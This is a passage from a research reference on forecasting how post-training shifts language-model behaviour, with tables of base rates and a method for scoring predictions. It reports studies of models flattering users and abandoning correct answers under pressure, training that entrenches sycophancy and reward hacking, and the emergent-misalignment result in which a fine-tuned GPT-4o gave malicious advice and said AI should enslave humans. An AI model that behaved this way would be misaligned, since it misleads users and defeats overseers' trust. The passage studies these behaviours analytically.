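| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
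| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

In all three families, the first two scores rose from base to finished model and the third fell. A theory that predicts "more sycophancy" can therefore be right or wrong depending on which test its author chooses.

Preference training, which researchers usually blame for sycophancy, raised sycophancy scores in four of these nine comparisons, lowered them in four and left them unchanged in one. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points. Most of the increase in flattery came during SFT. In Olmo 3, the largest increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came during the final reinforcement learning stage.

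Human preferences may still be the original source, because other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

Here too, the direction of the change depends on which checkpoint is the starting point. SmolLM3's rate of giving up correct answers was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after an intermediate stage of training, and 53.4% after SFT. SFT therefore lowered the rate relative to the base model but more than doubled it relative to the intermediate checkpoint.

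### Opposite results for the same behaviour

Yao and colleagues found that every post-trained version of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral gave up correct answers more often than its base version, at every level of initial confidence. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base versions mostly kept their answers. Yang and colleagues found that post-training made Tülu 3, which starts from the base Llama 3.1, less likely to give in, but Yao and colleagues found that it made the same model more likely to do so.

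The tests differ in ways that could explain this. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that offer arguments, and their models answered in free text, where a base model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user. Huang and Cai (2026) controlled for such changes in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user either state the opposite opinion or make a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. An early checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B abandoned the verdict it had been given 46% of the time after the neutral remark. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake this instability for sycophancy.

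A model can also appear less sycophantic just because it has become more confident. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 3 to 1, and a user's suggestion multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 5, so the model switches. If post-training raises the initial odds to 20 to 1, the same suggestion lowers them to 4 to 1 and the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion changed the odds by the same factor. The extra confidence also makes the model less likely to accept a correction when its answer is wrong.

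Yao and colleagues separated the two effects by placing the suggestion in the same message as the question. Post-training made the lead of the model's preferred answer about two to twenty times as large, measured on a logarithmic scale. Post-trained models therefore switched answers less often than base models, even though they gave the suggestion no less weight.

Base models also already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues found that the finished model ranked a pair of suggestions in the same order as its base in 196 of 200 comparisons. A theory that predicts a finished model will defer to experts would usually be right, but post-training would not be the reason for the deference.

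### Larger models often move the other way

Huang and Cai followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. On moral questions, they measured how much more often a model abandoned its verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. Between the base and the finished model, this difference typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points. Even within one family, it fell in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and rose in Olmo 3 7B Think.

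Their results on factual claims depend more clearly on size. The table gives the same difference, in percentage points, for models that received the conversation as plain text.

| Starting model | Base | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 39 | Instruct 50, Think 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | Tülu 3 12, Meta's Instruct 22, Hermes 3 25 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 35 | Instruct 29, Think 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | Meta's Instruct 9, Tülu 3 13, Hermes 3 16 |

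All five post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave in to users more than their base models did, while all five larger ones gave in less. With each family's chat template, the smaller models all still gave in more, but of the larger ones, two gave in less, two gave in more by three or four points, and one did not change.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar reversal with a different method. They tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 13 kinds of social pressure or context. Instruction tuning could make small models easier to sway from a correct answer, but it usually made large ones harder to sway, mainly by strengthening their initial preference for the truth. The two studies are not fully independent because they share some model families. Even so, a forecaster should not apply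 a base rate from 8B models to a much larger commercial model.

Predicting which questions a model will yield on is harder than predicting how much it will yield on average. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which the finished Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. Results from its own checkpoint after DPO identified 90% of them, while results from another finished model with the same base identified only 50%. Post-training had therefore made the two models sensitive on different sets of questions.

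### Sycophancy from neutral data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain why the same training stage can have opposite effects. They challenged models on 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of answers abandoned under pressure rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO lowered the share slightly. Yang and colleagues also found a rise in Olmo 3 and a fall in Tülu 3 at this stage, so the difference between the recipes is probably real.

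The cause seems to be the models that wrote the preference pairs. In about half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Under pressure, Qwen3 32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo model only on pairs of this kind, its rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure reached 35%, but it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that training favoured the smaller model's responses.

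Almost nothing in the data seemed to teach sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two writers mattered more than the preferred text.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs written by different combinations of models. The log ratio between the two writing models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When they rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy instead of lowering it. Testing the models that wrote the pairs therefore gives a forecaster a good basis for predicting whether DPO will raise or lower sycophancy, which is hard to guess from the use of DPO alone.

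### Consistency training

Some developers train a model to give consistent answers across repeated samples or reworded prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied how this affects misbehaviour. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave. To induce sycophancy, they used examples in which a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. In the test, the user's proposals were always wrong.

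Consistency training made base Llama 3.1 models confirm wrong answers more often, by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average change was −0.2 points. Across all models and methods, sycophancy fell in 25% of 174 runs. By contrast, the same kinds of training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored) in 63% of runs.

Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects a model against this increase, but comparing base and instruction-tuned versions cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. The experiment also measures how models respond to further training, so it does not show whether the original post-training made Llama more or less sycophantic.

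The direction of the change depends on how the model behaves before training. Irpan and colleagues had earlier applied consistency training to ordinary models, which usually gave non-sycophantic answers to neutral prompts, and the training reinforced that better behaviour. In the newer study, the models' own answers were often sycophantic before the training began.

### Politics and values

Evidence about political views is much thinner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 article on whose values the method carries (not the textbook of the same name), warns that RLHF can reinforce politically one-sided judgements and links this to the demographics of the people who evaluate responses. To estimate a base rate, researchers would need to ask base and finished models from several developers the same political questions. Perez's sycophancy questions don't provide this evidence,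 because they measure whether a model follows the user's politics, not which side it takes when the user expresses no view.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested broader values more systematically. They gave 106 models questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They placed the answers on ten dimensions from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, including achievement, tradition and security, and compared them with answers from about 95,000 people.

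Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved the models' average position in every family they compared, but in different directions. The shift pointed well away from the human average in earlier Llama models, deviated less in Llama 3.1, and pointed almost directly towards the human average in Qwen. A prediction that instruction tuning makes a model's values more human would therefore be right for Qwen but wrong for Llama.

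Instruction tuning also made each model's answers vary less, much as it reduces variety of meaning in ordinary text, so a prediction of less variety is fairly likely to be right.

Many finished models are far from the human average. The commercial models without public weights were on average 0.98 units from it and the open models 0.75, while people were on average 0.53 units from each other. Post-training may contribute to this, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much, because the commercial models' base versions aren't public.

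### Attribution of mind

Two studies from one team tested whether safety fine-tuning changes which things a model describes as having a mind. Both inferred the effect of the safety training by reversing it inside the finished versions of Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026) reported the first results, and Kim and colleagues extended them in July with more questions about beliefs and values. The table gives the July ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

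| Rated entity | Finished models | After reversal | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | not applicable |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural objects, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | not reported |

Every rise except the one for humans was statistically significant. The March study found the same pattern, with rises of 1.6 to 2.3 points for the four non-human categories and a borderline significant rise of 0.7 for humans (p = 0.050). The models also rated themselves higher on each of five traits. In July, for example, their ratings of their own consciousness rose from 2.31 to 4.61, and of having a soul from 2.35 to 4.83.

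The July study's title describes the result as restoring human beliefs, but this fits only some of the ratings. Reversal moved only the rating for animals closer to the human average. It moved the ratings for chatbots, technology and natural objects away from that average, which the finished models had already matched closely.

Religious and supernatural beliefs became stronger, in line with the paper's title. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6, and supernatural belief rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Across 95 questions from a large American social survey, the models' answers also moved closer to people's. When asked whether there is life after death, the models' average answer went from −0.73 to −0.07 on a scale from −1 (a firm no) to +1 (a firm yes), compared with +0.61 for people.

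A further experiment in the July study made the models more inclined to assert their own consciousness. Their ratings of themselves rose to 7.04 and their ratings of animals to 7.54, which is higher than people's. This supports the idea that a model's claims about itself affect how much mind it attributes to others. Ratings of humans again barely changed.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, did not change significantly in either study. In the July study, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on one test and rose by 0.2 on another. In the March study, accuracy on one of three tests fell by 4.2 points after reversal (p = 0.063), so a modest effect remains possible. Kim and colleagues also mention that suppressing claims of consciousness harmed theory of mind in all the models they examined when they began the work, but that this changed as new models came out. The lack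 of an effect may therefore be specific to these releases and not hold for safety training in general.

### Aims and side effects

Developers train models directly against claiming to be conscious. Kim and colleagues describe this as a central aim of alignment, because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. Predicting that post-training will lower a model's rating of its own mind is therefore much like predicting that it will make the model refuse more harmful requests. The same aim may cover claims about other chatbots, whose minds the models rate almost exactly as they rate their own.

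No such aim explains the lower ratings for animals and natural objects, or the weaker belief in God. These look like side effects, so a theory deserves more credit for predicting them. Sycophancy is also mostly a side effect, and many developers now try to remove it. Flattery may be partly intended, because the test counts emotional support as flattery, and a developer may want emotional support in moderation.

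The table gives a range only where several recipes provide evidence or the developers' aim is clear.

| Prediction | Record | Aim or side effect | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model agrees more with users' opinions than its base | Rose in SmolLM3, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Google's early models; no change in Perez's models | Side effect | 60–85% |
| Finished model flatters users more than its base | Rose in SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 | Partly an aim | 65–90% |
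| Finished model gives up correct answers more often than its base | Fell with argued rebuttals; rose with a bare challenge | Side effect | 30–70% |
| Finished model of about 8B yields more on factual claims | Rose in all five models | Side effect | 65–85% |
| Finished model of 32B or more yields more on factual claims | Fell in all five with plain text; mixed with a chat template | Side effect | 20–50% |
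| Preference training makes a model give in to pushback more | Rose in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3; fell in Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 | Side effect | 35–65% |
| Consistency training worsens sycophancy in an already sycophantic model | Fell in only 25% of runs; little change in instruction-tuned Llama | Side effect | 60–80% |
| Political views move in a given direction | No matched comparisons in these studies | Unclear | Too few cases |
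| Answers about values become less varied | Narrower in BLOOM, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 | Side effect | 70–90% |
| Values move towards the human average | Yes in Qwen; not in earlier Llama models | Unclear | Too few cases |
| Safety training lowers ratings of the model's own mind | Lower in three models from two companies | Aim | 75–95% |
| Safety training lowers ratings of minds in animals and nature, or belief in God | Lower in the same three models | Side effect | Too few cases |
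| Safety training harms theory of mind | No clear change in three models; harm in earlier ones | Side effect | Too few cases |

The sycophancy rows contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, because the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and several of the studies include models built on Llama 3.1. The mind-attribution rows all come from one team, which used a single set of three models and one way of estimating the effect. Giving the same questionnaire to base and post-trained models from five other families would add far more to the mind-attribution evidence than another study of Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

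## How often can the direction be guessed without a theory?

Counting past cases is one way to estimate how likely a result was without the theory. Another is to describe the experiment to someone who knows the field but does not hold the theory, and ask how likely the metric is to rise. Their answer can replace the base rate in the likelihood ratio. When there are too few past cases to count, it is the only figure available.

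As in the comparison with a base rate, a theory deserves credit mainly for correct predictions that differ from the informed forecaster's. This comparison is useful only if the forecaster is reasonably accurate, because a poor forecaster can make a predictable result look surprising.

### Forecasts of 269 machine-learning changes

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well language models forecast the effect of a change to machine-learning code. Three models proposed changes to working solutions for eight old competitions on the website Kaggle, such as predicting taxi fares or detecting toxic comments. Half the prompts asked for a change that would improve the score, and half for a plausible change that would make it worse. Five models then read the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted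 the new score. The analysis covers 269 changes.

| Forecaster | Direction right | Share of variance explained | Predicted change per unit of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Always guess "worse" | about 57% | none | none |
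| Guess what the proposer was aiming for | about 74% | none | none |

The last two rows follow from the paper's appendix, which reports how often each model's proposals raised the score. About 43% of all proposals did, so someone who always guessed "worse" would be right about 57% of the time. Someone who knew which proposals were meant to help, and assumed they all worked as intended, would be right about 74% of the time. The five forecasters did not have this information. Both figures are approximate because the appendix includes some failed runs.

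The forecasters therefore beat the trivial guess by 12 to 25 percentage points. Many of the changes had very small effects, whose direction may depend on how the data happened to be split. When Bansal and colleagues excluded effects smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, every model's accuracy rose.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. A theory could therefore earn credit for correctly predicting the size of an effect, even where the direction was easy to guess.

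In some cases, everyone predicted the wrong direction. To lower the score of a program that identifies dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score improved by one standard deviation.

These changes were made to small problems with runs of at most 15 minutes, and none involved safety fine-tuning or any other training of a language model. People have also discussed similar competitions in public for years. Even within this set, the share of variance that Opus 5.5 explained ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across tasks, so its 82% accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would forecast the effects of post-training.

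### Experts and trained forecasters

Human experts can do badly too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair of ideas, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Even the best performers on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached only 60%.

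Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a search tool for older papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%), only seven more than the experts. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it scored 77%.

The same model without this training scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the right answer both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%.

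The model reached the 77% when trained on outcomes alone, while training on its own written reasoning about the pairs left it at 48%. For this task, a large record of outcomes was more useful than the model's own explanations, which supports using past outcomes as a baseline.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested forecasts of exact scores instead of directions. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four AI research tasks, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each forecast's error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. If scores usually moved by four points and a forecast was off by two, the result was 0.5.

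As baselines, guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608, and guessing the best score so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated from the variation that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. They estimate that models have closed half the gap between the last-score guess and this limit.

### Forecasts of fine-tuning's side effects

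The test closest to post-training gave the least encouraging result. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether supervised fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a model worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or sycophantic. A model counted as worse only if the increase in that behaviour was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. Some datasets contained bad advice written for the purpose, some were harmless, and some were real post-training data with bad examples mixed in.

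The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always predicted no increase would be right about 78% of the time. On a balanced set, where that strategy scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour ranked the cases worse than chance.

A more structured forecaster reached 69.7%. One model read the dataset and rated how strongly it pushed towards the specific failure and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with the failure's base rate in earlier training runs and the target model's existing tendency towards it. The resulting probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for answering "22%" every time. The test used models and datasets that were not used to fit the formula, though it measured failures only with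 multiple-choice questions.

Leading models may do better on Kaggle problems because engineers have written much more about what improves a score there than about how one flawed dataset affects a model's honesty in other areas. Whatever the reason, asking a chatbot for a probability can give too weak a baseline for post-training, which makes a theory look better than it should. A forecaster who starts from the base rate and then reads the training data is a fairer baseline.

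Forecasts of side effects can also be right about direction but far off on size. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method used before fine-tuning predicted that one hidden behaviour would reach a rate of 23.2% in a version of Qwen2.5. The rate after training was 63.4%.

### A survey on emergent misalignment

Researchers occasionally measure how surprising a result is before they publish it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, while a control model trained on secure code did not. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

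Before releasing the paper, the team asked researchers who did not know the findings to judge how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, so the respondents could not tell which had occurred. Owain Evans, one of the team, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

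When the paper came out, several people online said they had expected the result, and Evans could point to the survey of what researchers had said beforehand. The blogger thezvi collected these exchanges in *On Emergent Misalignment* and concluded that most of these people were misremembering what they had thought. But one commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. The blogger gave this prediction only a little credit because it was correct but did not specify what would change.

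Evans called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said he was not aware of any theory that had predicted the effect. The survey is good evidence that the base rate was low, but "highly surprising" is hard to turn into a number. Suppose a theory had given the result a 95% chance. The result would multiply that theory's odds by 9.5 if "highly surprising" means a 10% chance, and by about 48 if it means 2%. Asking respondents for probabilities would have removed this ambiguity.

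Such a survey also helps assess later theories. Howson's approach to old evidence requires an estimate of what people would have expected if they had not known the result, and the team asked people before they knew it. The answers apply only to the time of the survey, because anyone who has since read about emergent misalignment will expect more of it. But knowing that the effect exists is not enough to predict where it will appear, as the poor forecasts in the test by Chen and colleagues show.

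### Forecasters who already know the answer

A forecaster who has already read the result can't serve as a baseline, because remembering an answer takes no skill at prediction. People can be asked whether they have read it, and Wen and colleagues discarded three answers from experts who had already read about both ideas in a pair. But a language model may have the result in its training data and be unable to report this reliably.

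To limit leaks, Wen and colleagues used only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the models' training data ended, and restricted the search tool to older papers. They also ran a stricter test on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. The trained system got 21 of them right (63.6%). Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weaker evidence of skill than the 77% score on the published pairs. The lower score could mean that the published pairs had leaked, or that the unpublished ones were harder. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid leaks by keeping their tasks secret.

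An informed forecaster should know the general record, but not the result being predicted. A new result can quickly become part of that record. For example, a forecaster who had read Kim and colleagues' March 2026 study would have given a high probability to the same shift in their July ratings of animals and objects. The July questions about belief in God and the supernatural were a better test because they were new.

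### Collecting forecasts before an experiment

Researchers who want this baseline have to collect it before they run the experiment, or at least before anyone outside the team learns the result. They first need to specify what the forecasters will predict, including the two models being compared, the prompts and the scoring rule. A forecast that "sycophancy" will rise is of little use when scores on two tests of sycophancy can move in opposite directions.

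It helps to ask forecasters an open-ended question first, because naming a metric suggests that it will change. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a language model, which sees only the training data and lists the behaviour changes it expects, most likely first, each specific enough to test. If no forecaster mentions an effect, that is some evidence that it was not obvious.

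The forecasters can then see a list of possible results that mixes the ones under test with others, as in the emergent misalignment survey. For each result, they give probabilities for a rise, a fall and no clear change. Without the third option, forecasters who expect no change would have to split their probability between a rise and a fall. They should also estimate the size of the change and list any related results they have read.

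Agreement among forecasters does not show that they are right. In the study by Wen and colleagues, individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, yet the majority did no better than chance. The list should therefore include some of the team's unpublished results, so the team can check the forecasters' accuracy and discount their probabilities if they do poorly.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, used language models to forecast planned experiments with and without an explanation of why the change should work. In one set of 72 experiments on predicting the toxicity of molecules, two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 64.5% less with the explanation. But the average error hardly changed, from 0.0206 without the explanation to 0.0204 with it. The error was about the same, at 0.0202, with an explanation written for another run of the same change.

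Reading an explanation made the forecasts more alike but not noticeably more accurate. The method can detect a useful explanation, though. When Ning and colleagues supplied one describing a mechanism they already knew to be at work, the average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. To deserve credit, a theory of post-training should likewise improve forecasters' predictions of results that neither they nor the theory's author have seen.

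## How should a set of predictions be scored against the known effects?

A theory about language models usually makes several predictions, and researchers often report the result as a count, such as three out of three. A count leaves out how likely each success was without the theory and how much one success raised the chance of the next.

### The known effects in one table

The table collects the main tallies for calibration, diversity, length, refusals, agreement with users and self-description. The percentages are this reference's estimates and involve judgement. Evidence is "strong" if models from at least four developers show the same effect or if developers check for the effect before release, "moderate" if models from two or three developers show it, and "weak" if the evidence comes from one developer or the results conflict.

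| Metric | Comparison | Usual direction | Main exceptions | Base rate for that direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, from token probabilities or agreement among samples | Base to finished | Rises | Chain-of-thought on easy problems; training that rewards calibration | 75–95% | Strong |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | Base to finished | Rises | Training that rewards calibration | 65–90% | Moderate |
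| Calibration error | SFT alone | Mixed | Families disagree | 35–65% for a rise | Weak |
| Calibration error | RLHF or DPO alone | Rises | Little change in some models already tuned on instructions | 65–90% | Moderate |
| Calibration error in mathematics | RLVR that rewards only correctness | Rises | One family tested | 60–85% | Weak |
| Variety of meaning | Base to finished | Falls | None found | 85–95% | Moderate |
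| Variety of meaning | SFT on a base model | Falls | No clear change for Llama programs | 70–90% | Moderate |
| Variety of meaning | DPO or RLHF after SFT | Falls | A few mathematics and code tasks | 80–95% | Moderate |
| Variety of meaning | RLVR after DPO | Mixed | Olmo 3's branches disagree | 35–65% for a rise | Weak |
| Variety of wording, stories and chat | Base to finished | Rises | Almost no change on one instruction set | 75–90% | Moderate |
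| Variety of wording, programs | Base to finished | Falls | No clear change after SFT alone | 70–90% | Moderate |
| Different acceptable answers, out of all answers | Base to finished | Rises | Fell on grade-school mathematics | 65–85% | Weak |
| Length of visible answer | RLHF, no length control | Rises | None found | 75–90% | Moderate |
| Length of visible answer | RLHF with length control | Mixed | Depends on the strength of the control | 35–65% for a rise | Weak |
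| Length of reasoning | RLVR, no length control | Mixed | Very long reasoning tends to shrink | 45–70% for a rise | Weak |
| Em dashes | Base to finished | Mixed | Companies differ | 30–70% for a rise | Weak |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Base to finished | Rises | Models with little safety training | 90–98% | Strong |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Release to successor | Mixed | Companies differ | 30–60% for a rise | Weak |
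| Refusals of harmful requests | Training without a safety goal | Falls | Safety score rose in one 32B model | 60–85% | Weak |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Base to finished | Rises | None found | 80–95% | Moderate |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Release to successor | Mixed | Companies differ | 35–65% for a rise | Weak |
| Agreement with users' opinions | Base to finished | Rises | No change in one early study | 60–85% | Moderate |
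| Giving up correct answers | Base to finished | Mixed | Depends on how the user objects | 30–70% for a rise | Weak |
| Yielding on factual claims | Base to finished, about 8B | Rises | None in five models | 65–85% | Moderate |
| Yielding on factual claims | Base to finished, 32B or more | Falls | Mixed with a chat template | 50–80% | Weak |
| Variety of answers about values | Base to finished | Falls | Few families tested | 70–90% | Moderate |
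| Rating of the model's own mind | Safety training | Falls | None in three models | 75–95% | Moderate |
| Ratings of minds in animals and nature | Safety training | Falls | One team, three models | Too few cases | Weak |
| Political views | Base to finished | Unknown | No matched comparisons | Too few cases | None |

### From a count to a rate

A small count can make a raw share too extreme. If a metric fell in 9 of 10 independent model families, the raw share is 90%. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case in each direction, gives (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 83%. If every rate was equally plausible before the count, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 64% and 97%.

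A forecaster who already has a rate from a broader class can use it in place of the imaginary cases:

estimated rate = (cases in the predicted direction + m × broader rate) / (all cases + m)

Here m is the weight given to the broader rate, measured in cases. Laplace's rule sets m = 2 and the broader rate to 50%. Suppose calibration gets worse in 85% of all families, and the forecaster gives this rate the weight of four cases. If calibration improves in the first two models trained by some new method, the estimated chance that it gets worse in the next one is (0 + 4 × 0.85) / (2 + 4), or 57%.

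Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Checkpoints in one family are not, because they share pretraining data, a base model and much of the training recipe. If a metric fell in all ten checkpoints from two families, Laplace's rule gives a 92% chance that it will fall in the next case when each checkpoint counts as a case, but only 75% when each family does. The right figure is usually in between. With five checkpoints in each family and a correlation of 0.8 between members of the same family, the standard correction for clustered data reduces the ten to about 2.4 independent cases, which gives 77%.

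Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, but one is the base model and the other 12 descend from it, so they are not 13 independent cases. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat model has less informative confidence than its base, which adds a generation to Meta's record but does not add another developer. Related cases are more useful for predicting a close relative, so someone forecasting the next Olmo model should give the Olmo record more weight than someone forecasting a different company's model.

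### How the published record can mislead

Researchers are more likely to publish a change than a lack of one. Suppose calibration gets worse in 12 of 20 families, and researchers publish all 12 results but only 4 of the other 8. The published rate is then 12 out of 16, or 75%, although the true rate is 60%. An inflated base rate gives a theory too little credit for a success and too small a penalty for a failure. Selective publication can also make a theory look better by hiding its failed predictions.

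Leaving the choice of metric open also inflates the rate. If four independent scores each have a 50% chance of falling, at least one falls 94% of the time. Suppose each score would have a 95% chance of falling if a theory were true. A fall in a score chosen in advance multiplies the theory's odds by 1.9, while a fall in at least one of the four multiplies them by only 1.07.

This freedom exists for diversity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares studies of post-training and finds that "diversity" refers to different things in different studies. In one study, alignment made separate responses more alike, but each response became longer and contained more viewpoints. In another, instruction tuning tended to increase variety in wording but reduce variety in sentence structure and meaning.

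In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) derives a general limit on tests whose result is only "significant" or "not significant". A significant result multiplies the odds that an effect exists by the test's power divided by its false-positive rate. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the multiplier is 16. Pollanen shows that an unlimited search through ways of analysing the data reduces the multiplier to 1, even if every researcher acts in good faith.

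The multiplier of 16 applies to the odds that the effect is real, but the odds of a theory about the effect rise much less. If the effect would appear in 85% of models even if the theory were false, finding it multiplies the theory's odds by at most 1.18.

### Predictions that succeed together

Credit in bits adds up only across independent predictions. If three predictions each have a base rate of 80%, each success is worth at most 0.32 bits, and three independent successes are worth at most 0.97. But if success on the first makes each of the others 95% likely, the second and third are worth at most 0.07 bits each, and the total is at most 0.47. Without the theory, all three would then succeed 72% of the time, compared with 51% if they were independent.

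A reader can score a set of predictions one at a time, asking how likely each success was given the earlier ones. The order does not affect the total score, as long as the reader's probabilities are consistent.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) preregistered three predictions about OLMo 2 7B: the diversity of its responses would fall from the base model to SFT, from SFT to DPO, and from the base model to the finished one. The paper introduces a diversity score that measures how unpredictable each response remains to a separate model that has read the others. It reports that all three predictions came true on two sets of prompts. On the larger set, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 for the finished model.

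The third prediction adds almost nothing to the other two. Once diversity has fallen at both earlier stages, the finished model can match the base only if the last stage reverses both falls, and here the last stage changed the diversity score by only 0.005. With base rates of 80%, 88% and 90%, from the middle of the ranges above, adding the three credits separately gives at most 0.66 bits. If the third success was 99% likely given the first two, the total is at most 0.52 bits. Success on a second set of prompts adds little more, because the models are the same.

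The paper's table gives a corrected p-value of 1.0 for the fall from SFT to DPO on the larger set, but the text calls this fall significant. The average fall was 0.675 standard deviations across 150 prompts, so the p-value is probably a misprint.

The study was testing a new diversity score, not a theory of post-training. A high base rate is useful for that, because a score that missed such a well-documented effect would probably be faulty.

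### Scoring the claims about calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues' claim that post-training breaks calibration was a safe prediction by 2025. Kadavath and colleagues had already reported poor calibration after RLHF in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They called this "not surprising", because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that gets the most reward. They also found that raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration. By September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense were stating as an established fact that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration.

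The theory's finer predictions were less expected. The theory gives no reason for SFT to damage calibration, and DPO did much more damage than SFT in the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) had earlier found nearly the opposite, that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and RLHF afterwards had little further effect.

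The table shows scores for five results. The base rates for the last two are guesses at what an informed forecaster would have said, and the theory's probabilities are also estimates.

| Result | Base rate | Theory's probability | Outcome | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models are worse calibrated than base models | 85% | 90% | Correct | +0.08 |
| SFT does little harm (Mistral) | 50% | 80% | Correct | +0.68 |
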